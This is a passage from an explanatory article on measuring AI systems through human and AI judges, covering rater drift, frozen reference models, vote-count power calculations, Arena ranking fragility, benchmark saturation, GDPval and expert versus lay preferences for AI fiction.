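This reordering is surprising because most of the judges scored all 19 summaries of any article they took on, so a harsh judge should have lowered every source's average by about the same amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate one model for all the sources, so they fitted the model to each source separately. Separate fits don't necessarily share a zero point, which may explain part of the change in order.

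The same methods apply when the judge is an AI model. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted Rasch models to hate-speech ratings from nine language models and found that these AI judges differed from human judges in severity. Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each new version of an AI judge as a new reviewer. A company that upgrades its judging model would therefore need to have the old and new versions score some of the same work.

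### What if the judges change over time?

A severity correction usually assumes that each judge's standard stays the same. In the nine batches that A and B shared, the gap between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. The gap varied more than chance would explain, but it did not grow or shrink steadily.

*Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations* (Finkelstein, Camp and Clark, 2023) found that individual listeners in speech tests also change over time. The usual confidence interval for a test leaves out both this variation and chance differences in which listeners take part, so the result looks more repeatable than it is. The paper recommends giving each listener fewer samples.

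Spreading the same number of ratings across more listeners makes a panel's average severity less dependent on who is in it. As a rough calculation, suppose listeners' severity varies with a standard deviation of half a point. If ten listeners give 100 ratings each, the panel's average severity has a standard error of about 0.16 points. If 100 listeners give ten ratings each, the total is still 1,000 ratings, but the standard error falls to 0.05. The drawback is that ten ratings give only a rough estimate of any one listener's severity. A large panel has less need for those estimates than a small one because individual differences in severity largely average out.

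A larger panel doesn't help if all the judges change in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could cause such a shared change in the workers who compare answers to train AI models, but it presents no data on whether this happens.

The interview study can't rule out a change in both reviewers' standards either. The largest jump in the adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after engineers had last updated the live agent. Zhang and Esposito suggest that the update took time to have its full effect, that someone made an unrecorded change, or that the mix of applicants shifted. But reviewer B had also just arrived, and the adjusted index would have jumped in the same way if both reviewers had relaxed their standards while they settled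 into working together.

Complaints from applicants suggest that at least some of the improvement was real. From May to September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. Many people who have a bad interview never complain, so the tickets indicate the direction of the change better than its size. Mixing some of the March recordings into the August batches would have tested more directly whether the reviewers had changed.

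### Keeping some of the work unchanged

Organisers can tell a change in the judges from a change in the system by using a frozen reference, an item they keep unchanged and hide among the new work in each period. Because the item stays the same, a change in its score suggests that the judges have changed. Suppose the reference scores 3.8 in spring and 3.5 in autumn, while the latest version of a chatbot in each period scores 3.9. If the judges' shift affects both equally, the chatbot has improved by 0.3 points.

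Chen and colleagues tested this idea on their Arena data, in which voters became more likely to reject both answers from unchanged models. For each of the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months, they estimated how much rejections rose from month to month on pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted those monthly changes from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. For example, if rejections rose by six points on the other pairs and seven on the model's own, one point would remain.

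Before the subtraction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average increase across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. Someone tracking each model separately would have concluded that nearly all were getting worse. After the subtraction, the average trend was 0.19 points a month. Rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one.

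The test shows that most of the drift was common to all the models, so votes on some of them can correct the verdicts on others. But the judges may not have caused the drift. If everyone had started asking harder questions, rejections would have risen for all the models, and the subtraction would have removed that rise too. Chen and colleagues point out that fixed pairs of requests and answers would be a stricter reference, because both the question and the model would stay the same.

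Even a fixed reference item corrects for a change in the judges only if that change affects its score as much as it affects the others. If voters learn to spot invented facts, an old model that invents many will lose more approval than a careful new one, and adding the old model's loss back to the new model's score will make that score too high. The range of work in the test can also distort the correction, since listeners' scores depend on what else they hear. Using several references that differ in quality and in their faults would show whether the shift is the same for all of them.

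The Blizzard Challenge used a looser kind of reference. In 2009, the organisers entered three systems from earlier contests as benchmarks (King and Karaiskos, 2009, *The Blizzard Challenge 2009*). One was based on Festival, which joins fragments of recorded speech, and two used HTS, which generates speech from a statistical model. King and Karaiskos still advised against comparing scores across years, but thought an entrant's rank relative to the benchmarks might be comparable. When one team asked to withdraw after the listening test, they kept its results because its samples had already influenced how listeners scored the other systems.

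King (2014), in *Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech*, concluded that the benchmarks had allowed "some limited comparisons" between years, such as whether a system was better or worse than Festival. Many later entrants that, like Festival, joined recorded fragments of speech were no better than it, so it remained a useful benchmark for them.

But the organisers had fixed only the method for building the benchmark. Each contest supplied recordings of a speaker from which the teams built their voices, and a benchmark built from a different speaker could sound better or worse. When Cooper and Yamagishi played systems from many contests to the same listeners, the best entrant from 2016 scored 3.63, significantly below the 4.01 of the best from 2013. They think the different recordings were the likely cause.

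Even the samples of human speech, which marked the top of the scale, differed between contests. The 2008 and 2009 contests used the same English speaker, yet listeners in the joint test significantly preferred the 2009 samples. Cooper and Yamagishi listened to both sets and found the 2009 audio much cleaner.

### Linking comparisons through a shared opponent

Pairwise comparisons need a fixed opponent, rather than a fixed score, to link results from different years. Suppose votes in 2025 put model A 100 points above a frozen model R, and votes from different people in 2026 put model B 150 points above R. B then rates 50 points above A. This holds even if the 2026 voters were much harsher, because their harshness applies equally to both models in a comparison and cancels out.

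The link still depends on judges' preferences staying the same. If voters in 2025 like long answers and voters in 2026 prefer short ones, R, which gives long answers, will lose more often without having changed, and B's rating will be too high. Comparing each judge's earlier and later votes doesn't solve this, because the judges may all have changed their taste.

References also become less useful as the systems improve. In May 2023 the strongest chatbot on Arena was a demanding opponent, but by August 2024 four in five of the places in the site's battles went to chatbots with higher ratings than that. The average rating rose by 245 points over those fifteen months. At that pace, a model that was average at the start would be 400 points below average after about two years.

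The Bradley–Terry formula shows how much information is lost. The uncertainty of a rating gap depends on p × (1 − p), where p is the stronger side's chance of winning. This product is largest when the sides are evenly matched and shrinks towards zero as one of them becomes certain to win. For 1,000 votes between a new system and a reference, it gives:

| New system's lead (points) | Expected wins for the reference | Standard error of the lead (points) |
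|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 11 |
| 200 | 240 | 13 |
| 400 | 91 | 19 |
| 800 | 10 | 55 |

When a new system leads the reference system by 800 points, organisers need about 25 times as many votes to measure the lead as precisely as in an even match. If the reference loses every vote, the formula sets no upper limit on the lead. Two new systems that both beat the reference every time could therefore be far apart in strength, and comparing each with the reference would not show the difference.

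Organisers can avoid losing precision as systems improve by adding a newer reference while the old one still wins sometimes. With 2,000 votes, a direct comparison between the old reference and a new system rated 800 points higher has a standard error of about 39 points. Adding a reference rated halfway between them, and using half the votes to compare it with each, reduces the error to about 27 points. Each extra link adds some error, but a chain of close contests can still be more precise than a single lopsided one.

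If judges already reject a reference every time, they can't reject it more often when their standards rise. Ordinary scores have a similar problem. In the interview study, the typical criterion got full marks in more than 90% of recordings, which left little room to show further improvement.

### Should all drift be removed?

People's needs can change along with their standards. Someone who once wanted a chatbot to write a short function may now need it to build a whole program. An old model that can't do this has become less useful to that person, even though its answers haven't changed in quality. A company that removed this change from its figures would overestimate how satisfied its customers are.

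Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing two measures, one that holds the standard fixed and one that reflects what people want now. In their data, voters on Arena rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles in August 2024. By then, the rejection rate on unchanged pairs had risen 17.8 percentage points since May 2023. Subtracting that rise suggests that, by the standards of May 2023, voters would have rejected both answers in only about 3% of the August battles. The estimate is rough because the shift may have been smaller for the best new models and may include the effect of harder requests. The 3% comes closer to measuring how much the models improved, while the 20.6% measures how often they still disappointed users.

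Developers who train models on such verdicts face the same choice. A label of "acceptable" from 2023 reflects a lower standard than the same label from 2024, so pooling the two mixes standards. If judges recorded preference and acceptability separately, as Chen and colleagues suggest, developers could keep using the old preferences while collecting new verdicts on acceptability.

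## When can judges no longer tell the best systems apart?

Based on Arena's text ranking of November 2026, voters comparing the top two models should have preferred the leader only about 51 times in 100. Most panels would report no difference between two systems this close. That result could mean the systems are equally good, but it has at least three other possible explanations.

Listeners may give two voices the top score, and then the scores can't show which is better. In Cooper and Yamagishi's study, listeners told the best voices apart far more often when they didn't also hear the weaker ones, so the test with all the voices had probably hidden differences that people could hear.

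Judges may be unable to notice the difference between two systems. For example, readers may not know that one of two medical summaries gives the wrong dose. More votes from these readers won't reveal the error, but a pharmacist might notice it immediately.

The panel may also be too small. A real but slight preference easily disappears among a few hundred votes.

Even a reliable 50–50 result doesn't prove that the judges see no difference. Half of them may prefer long answers and half short ones. Asking the same judges again would help show which is happening, because those with a settled taste should repeat their verdicts more often than those who guessed.

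### How many votes does a small preference take?

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a preference where none exists, and want an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a real one. With n decisive votes, meaning votes that pick a winner, a system's share of the votes has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. To count as significant at the 5% level, the share must land at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. For an 80% chance of landing there, the true preference must lie another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. If δ is the true preference minus one half, then:

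δ = 2.80 × 0.5/√n, which gives n = 1.96/δ²

(The 1.96 in the second formula is 1.40 squared. That it matches the 1.96 standard errors is a coincidence.)

| True preference | Decisive votes, 80% power | Decisive votes, 90% power | All votes at 80% power if 21% are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 260 | 250 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 | 990 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 | 6,200 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 | 24,900 |

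Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. Ties add to that total, and they are most common between closely matched systems. Among pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4%. For pairs within ten percentage points of an even split, the median was 21.1%, the rate in the last column. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides doesn't reduce the total, because a tie carries no information about which system is better.

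Small panels can hide a real difference between systems or exaggerate it. Suppose that people prefer system A to system B 52% of the time and a company collects 200 votes. The company has only about a 9% chance of getting a statistically significant result, so it will usually conclude that the systems are equal. If it does get a significant result in A's favour, A must have won at least about 57% of the votes, so the company will think A's lead is more than three times its real size.

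Lee stresses that an inconclusive test is not evidence that two systems are equal. To show that they are nearly equal, a panel has to rule out the differences that would matter. An even split of 780 votes has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which rules out a 55% preference but not a 52% one.

Lee also suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the lead before deciding how many more to collect. This works for large leads but is too rough for small ones. With 50 votes, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so the pilot can't distinguish a 52% preference from a 56% one, although the first takes about 4,900 votes to detect and the second about 550.

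### What the "KL budget" measures

Lee describes the limit on what a panel can detect as a "KL budget", after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The budget is the total evidence in the votes, calculated as the number of votes multiplied by how much an average vote helps to tell a real preference from a coin toss. Near an even split, one vote contributes about 2δ², where δ is the difference between the preference rate and 0.5. That is 0.005 for a 55% preference and 0.08 for a 70% preference, so one vote on the clearer pair provides about as much evidence as sixteen on the closer one.

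Whatever the method of analysis, the rate of false alarms and the rate of missed differences must add up to at least ½e^(−K), where K is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the votes expected if judges prefer one system and those expected if they have no preference. For 100 votes on a 55% preference, K is about 0.5, so the two rates add up to at least 30%.

Organisers may be able to detect a difference with fewer votes by choosing the questions. Suppose that two chatbots are equally good at nine kinds of request, but voters prefer the first 70% of the time on a tenth kind, tax questions. If all ten kinds are equally common, the overall preference is 52%, which takes about 4,900 votes to detect. Detecting the preference on tax questions alone takes about 50. Organisers who don't know where the difference lies can collect some votes on each kind, then concentrate the rest where the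 gap looks largest. The result would show that one chatbot is better at tax questions, which may not be what the organisers wanted to know.

Lee proves that if judges prefer one system 52% of the time on every kind of request, no way of distributing the votes does substantially better than sampling requests in proportion to how common they are. Real votes seem closer to this case. When Lee replayed old Arena votes under both strategies, concentrating them did not help on average. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 prepared questions on which experts compared six models, concentrating votes raised the average chance of detecting a difference only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

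Lee argues that prepared questions also make verdicts more consistent. For pairs of models that appeared in both tests, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from question to question on Arena as on MT-Bench. The paper's claim that this consistency produces larger leads is less convincing. It reports a median lead over an even split of 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Arena, and the closest tenth of pairs were also closer on MT-Bench. But the two sets contain different pairs, 15 in one and 34 in the other, so these figures can't show whether the claim is true.

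All these calculations treat votes as independent. If voters share a passing taste or have read the same news story, each additional vote partly repeats the others. Under Lee's formula, if the correlation between all votes is 0.001, any number of votes carries at most as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A panel could then never detect a 55% preference with 90% power, which takes 1,050 independent votes. Lee checked Arena for correlation among votes on the same request and found almost none, but more than 99.9% of the requests for a given pair of systems appeared only once, so there were almost no repeated requests to check.

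Ratings by the same person are a more likely source of dependence. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two systems using real ratings of offensive comments. One simulated system matched the human raters, while the other had 30% of its answers scrambled. The raters had worked through the comments in batches of 20. The simulation needed 500 ratings to show a significant difference in accuracy when it ignored these batches, but 2,500 when it kept each batch with its raters.

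### Judges who contradict themselves

Some of the noise in a panel comes from people who judge the same work differently on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person in PRISM, a collection of scores that people gave to chatbot responses. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an identical exchange in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a routine greeting and an offer of help.

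Of the conflicting pairs, 44 had exactly the same text from the same model, yet their scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers picked these pairs because the scores disagreed, so the average doesn't measure how inconsistent people usually are. In 25 of the 44, they judged that the content, such as a routine greeting, gave people no basis for a real preference.

Wording can also change a person's ratings. In a second collection, PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. The same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases and were within 15 points in 71%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's control systems and 0 to a similar request about maximising its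 power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second might be read as an engineering question, so some of these differences may reflect reasonable interpretation rather than carelessness.

In a pairwise comparison, random votes pull the measured preference toward 50%. If a fifth of voters choose at random, a true preference of 55% appears as 54%, and detecting it takes about 1,230 votes instead of 780. Collecting more votes can compensate for this kind of noise.

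Rating errors that tend to go in one direction don't average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The scale may cause part of this bias, because 100 is the maximum and a careless rating of a request that deserves 100 can only be too low.

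### How secure is first place?

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes would have to be deleted to change the leader of a ranking. Trying every combination of votes would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings in full. The method may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader, but the full recalculation confirms every reversal it reports.

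In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two changed which model ranked first. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it moved from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

Upsets like these have the most influence because Bradley–Terry ratings depend on the difference between actual and expected results. A model that loses an even match scores 0.5 less than expected, while one that loses a match it should win 90% of the time scores 0.9 less. Still, for a model with 5,000 votes against opponents of mixed strength, deleting one such upset would raise its rating by only about a sixth of a point. If two deletions could reverse the order, the two versions of GPT-4 must have had nearly equal ratings. With a gap of a third of a point, voters would prefer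 the higher-rated model about 50.05% of the time, and detecting that preference directly would take millions of votes.

The result is therefore a weaker criticism of the voters than it first appears. Huang and colleagues ran the same check on basketball, where points decide the winner, and could change the top team by deleting 17 of 109,892 games. On MT-Bench they had to delete 92 of 3,355 verdicts, or 2.7%, to replace GPT-4 with Claude-v1 at the top. They suggest that expert judges and careful questions made that ranking harder to change. A wider gap between the top two models, in a ranking of only six, could also explain it, since their results show that the number of votes needed to change the leader depends largely on the size of that gap. Rankings based on AI judges were not consistently easier or harder to change than those based on people.

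The top of Arena's text ranking is still crowded. A rough calculation shows how many votes it would have taken to separate the leading models in November 2026, assuming that each model meets evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already well known:

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Votes needed for each model, 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| First and fifteenth | 34 | 1,600 |
| First and second | 7 | 39,000 |
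| Average neighbours in the top fifteen | 2.4 | 320,000 |

Arena's 9.2 million votes amount to an average of about 43,000 appearances per model, and a new model can join the list after 1,000. These counts are enough to show that the first model is better liked than the fifteenth, but not to rank all fifteen reliably. Many of these models will be obsolete before they collect enough votes.

### What counts as saturation?

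When a ranking can't separate its top systems, it may have reached the limit of what it can measure, or several companies may be at a similar stage. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test "saturated" only if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, it calls the test "stagnant". A stagnant test may become useful again when someone builds a better model.

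They studied 60 written tests for language models, most of which have answers that a computer can check. For each one, they compared the best score with the fifth best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. It was at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high, for 29 of the 60 tests.

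That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. Because the tests ranged from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a test with 10,000 questions. By ordinary statistics the gap is about five standard errors, so the test separates the two models easily. With the square root, the gap is only half a standard error and the index is 0.78, which counts as "high". When they tried the calculation with the full number of questions, the tests stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five. The index also doesn't account for whether scores are near the ceiling, so some of the 29 may be stagnant by the paper's own definition. The comparisons between kinds of test are more trustworthy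 than the total.

Larger tests were less saturated, as expected from sampling statistics. Older tests were somewhat more saturated, with 54.5% of those over five years old having a high index compared with 42.9% of those under two, but chance could explain the trend. Neither asking for free answers instead of multiple choice nor keeping the questions secret made a clear difference, though only four tests kept their questions secret.

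Tests that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of a similar age. This fits the idea that specialists can find questions that still separate strong systems, though the experts may also have set out to write harder tests. This advantage doesn't last indefinitely. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an expert-made test that had held up. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September 2026, OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% on the newer ARC-AGI-3 and calls that test saturated. But the score depends on the software around the model. According to EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs the test recorded only 62.7% with its standard software.

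Human panels that compare systems in pairs have an advantage over tests of this kind because they can always bring in a stronger opponent, while organisers who run out of difficult questions must write new ones. One of the most expensive panels in AI may soon need a stronger opponent.

### GDPval, or what happens when the human usually loses

OpenAI built GDPval to measure how well AI models do professional work. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, from nursing to film editing (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

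For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI model's work with the human's, without being told which was which. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged every attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so testing one model could take a working year of professional time. With comparisons this slow, few organisations could collect the 4,900 decisive votes needed to detect a 52% preference.

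The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. An AI grader that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading.

In the first results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure counts ties in the model's favour, so the professional won outright slightly more than half the time. The rate then rose quickly. OpenAI gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, which The Next Web (2026) reported on 5 March 2026. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI gives 84.9%, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

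The latest gains are too small to interpret. If OpenAI kept the 2025 design, each model had 1,980 comparisons, nine per task. The 1.9-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could then be due to chance even if all the comparisons were independent, and those that share a task are not. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells for more demanding work, scored 82.3%, below the ordinary GPT-5.5.

Disagreement among graders may also put a ceiling on a model's score. If we ignore ties and assume that every grader is equally likely to depart from the majority opinion on a task, an agreement rate of 71% means that each grader sides with the majority roughly 82% of the time. A model whose work was better on every task would then still lose about 18% of its comparisons. The real ceiling is probably higher and may rise, because graders should agree more often as the AI's lead becomes more obvious. Even so, some of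 a model's remaining losses will be due to disagreement among graders rather than worse work.

When human work usually loses to the models, using it as the common opponent also means that graders need many more votes to tell the models apart. Suppose one model beats the professionals 85% of the time and another beats them 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the second would beat the first in about 61% of direct contests. Graders would need about 150 decisive votes to detect that difference by comparing the two models directly, but about 680 votes per model, or nearly 1,400 in total, if they compared each model with the human work.

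Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw this and describe the test as having no upper limit, because OpenAI could replace the human work with the output of increasingly strong models. That would help judges tell the leading systems apart again, but it would change what a win means. A model that scores 50% against professionals produces work about as good as what an employer now pays for, whereas a score of 60% against last year's model shows progress but not whether either model's work is good enough to use. Repeating a few comparisons with human work each year would still show how the models compare with professionals.

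OpenAI has since given GDPval less prominence. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that the company had reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's economists still use the test. Their paper *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares gains on GDPval with how much business customers used the newer models. Departments whose tasks had seen larger gains tended to increase their use faster, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, a correlation at least that strong would appear about 15% of the time even if gains and use were unrelated.

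GDPval's graders also gave written reasons for their choices, which can help distinguish models with similar win rates. In 2025, GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often for not following instructions. A customer can fix an ugly slide in a minute but may not notice that a model left out part of the task.

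## Do experts judge better than the public, or just differently?

Trained writers and ordinary readers can compare the same two passages and prefer different ones. The writers may notice faults that ordinary readers miss, or the two groups may enjoy different things. In translation, there is good evidence that experts catch errors the public overlooks. The evidence for fiction is weaker, although experts agree with each other far more than members of the public do.

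### Two groups of readers, the same excerpts

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each excerpt of up to 450 words, a writer received twenty passages by the author, a description of the style and an outline of the content. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions.

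Judges then saw a human excerpt beside an AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. The expert judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the lay judges were 516 college-educated readers from the United States and Britain. The researchers preregistered the study, putting their hypotheses and planned analysis on record in advance.

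For a second round, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the collected books of 30 living authors, one author at a time. They left out the passages that the writers had to imitate.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI excerpt 70% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, and the odds of choosing the human excerpt are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

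odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

Here p is the share of choices that went to the AI. A ratio above 1 favours the AI, and one below 1 favours the human writer. Because the formula squares the odds, it makes preferences look stronger than they are. In the example the ratio is 5.4, but readers chose the AI only 2.3 times as often as the human. The table gives both the ratio and the AI's share of the choices.

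| Judges and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Lay judges, writing quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Experts, closeness of style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Lay judges, closeness of style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

When judging writing quality, experts strongly preferred human writing to the prompted models' writing, while the public preferred the AI's. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI writing, the public by a wider margin. The experts' preference was modest, with a confidence interval from about 52% to 63%. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz. Of the more than 86,000 readers who compared human and AI passages, 54% preferred the AI's, although people who choose to take such a quiz may not be typical readers.

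These results concern short imitations and may not extend to original or longer work. Fine-tuning trained GPT-4o for this exact task, turning an outline into a passage in one author's style, and it used whole books, while the human writers had twenty excerpts to learn from. The second round also tested only 30 pieces of AI writing, because each fine-tuned model contributed one excerpt, which was compared with three human ones.

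### Experts share a standard

The two groups differed even more in how much their members agreed with one another. On the prompted pairs, the experts' kappa was 0.41 for quality and 0.58 for style, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for the lay judges. On the fine-tuned pairs, the experts' kappa was 0.67 for quality and 0.54 for style, compared with 0.12 and 0.26 for the lay judges.

These kappas, combined with how often each group chose the fine-tuned AI, imply that two experts agreed about the quality of a pair roughly 84% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two lay judges agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 58% by chance. One lay judge's choice is therefore a poor predictor of another's, but the group's average is still reliable because 21 lay judges assessed each of the 90 fine-tuned pairs.

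The experts agreed most about quality when their overall preference between human and AI writing was closest to even. They must often have agreed that the human excerpt was better in one pair and the AI excerpt was better in another, so they shared a standard that did more than separate human writing from AI writing.

The experts' shared standard isn't necessarily correct. They had attended similar programmes, and people who learned the same rules tend to agree whether or not the rules are good. One of the experts later compared the sameness of AI prose to "the homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs" (the Master of Fine Arts is the usual American degree for writers).

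### How the experts reacted

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a follow-up, examined the reasons behind the verdicts. It used the same 28 experts and the same kind of comparison, so it isn't an independent replication. Its lay panel had 131 judges, and a majority vote decided each pair. On quality, experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of the prompted pairs and the AI excerpt in 62.2% of the fine-tuned ones. Lay judges preferred the AI excerpt in 56.0% of the prompted pairs and 68.9% of the fine-tuned ones.

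The follow-up found no significant difference between experts and lay judges after fine-tuning. But with only 90 pairs, the 6.7-point gap has a standard error of about seven points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The first study, which analysed thousands of individual verdicts, found a difference between the two groups.

In their written reasons, lay judges often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. Experts wrote more, averaging 126 words to the lay judges' 79, and pointed more often to particular lines, the narrator's perspective or an image. Two experts who judged an imitation of the French writer Annie Ernaux both objected that it over-explained the class difference between the characters.

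A few weeks later, 21 of the experts agreed to an interview. Beforehand, each received ten verdicts in which a judge had preferred an AI excerpt to the expert's own writing, and five in which the expert had preferred an AI excerpt to another writer's work. One was "pretty horrified". Another, who edits school essays and had felt confident about spotting AI, called the fine-tuned excerpts "surprising and frightening". None of these verdicts favored the human writing, which probably made the shock worse.

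One expert admitted to looking "primarily for just readability", which many lay judges had also praised. The experts' standards were therefore sometimes closer to the public's than their longer explanations suggest. Some writers responded that writing is valuable for other reasons, such as what the process gives the writer. That may be a good reason to write, but a blind comparison of two excerpts can't test it.

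### The case for taste

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that readers disagree mainly because they value different things. They combined five earlier collections of verdicts, with 1,471 stories and 101 judges, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, readability, range of themes and changes of mood. They picture a story's appeal to a reader as a weighted sum:

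appeal = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Each x measures one feature of the story, and each w is the importance the reader gives that feature. Suppose story A scores 0.9 for readability and 0.4 for range of themes, while story B scores 0.5 and 0.9. A reader who weights these features at 0.7 and 0.3 prefers A, by 0.75 to 0.62. A reader with the opposite weights prefers B, by 0.78 to 0.55, so the two disagree even though neither has overlooked anything.

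Readers' preferences didn't follow such a simple sum, so Marco and colleagues trained a more flexible statistical model to predict each reader's choices. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most to the predictions, and found two profiles. "Surface-focused" readers, mostly lay judges, cared about readable but rich prose, including complex sentences and a varied vocabulary. "Holistic" readers, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and emotional tone. Literature students fell into both groups.

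The groups matched expertise even though the grouping method had no data on who was an expert. However, each collection had its own stories as well as its own judges. A feature can help predict choices only if the stories differ in it, so two readers may have ended up in the same group partly because they had read the same stories.

The same problem affects the share of comparisons in which readers preferred AI. The paper discusses this figure for four of the five collections:

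| Judges | Human writers | AI | Preferred the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | Twelve language models | 23.0% |
| 6 literary critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Authors from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

More expert judges liked the AI's writing less, but they were also comparing it with better human writers. Business students might have preferred the *New Yorker* stories too. Chakrabarty and colleagues provide better evidence that the groups differ, because both groups judged the same pairs.

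There is a similar dispute about poetry. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that readers preferred poems by ChatGPT to poems by well-known poets. Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, object that 90.4% of those readers seldom read poetry and about two thirds didn't know the poets. This is a good reason not to apply the result to regular poetry readers. It doesn't show that the participants were wrong to prefer the ChatGPT poems, unless experience makes people better judges of poetry, which is the point in dispute.

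The same paper offers a little evidence that it does. Literary scholars rated very short stories in Spanish without knowing who wrote them, and tended to rate more experienced authors' stories higher. The sample was small, and experienced authors may simply know which conventions scholars admire.

### How could a fault be told from a difference in taste?

A lay judge who read an imitation of David Foster Wallace complained that its sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace was known for very long sentences. The complaint is a mistake if the question was how well the excerpt imitates him, as anyone with one of his books could check, but it is a matter of taste if the question was whether the excerpt is pleasant to read.

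*DramaGrow* (Zhang and Su, 2026) separates checkable faults from preferences in AI-written Chinese drama scripts. For example, if a character acts on a secret they haven't learned, that is a fault, and any careful reader can confirm it against the story outline. Where no such check exists, Zhang and Su count a verdict as a shared preference if at least four of five judges choose the same version, and otherwise as a real disagreement.

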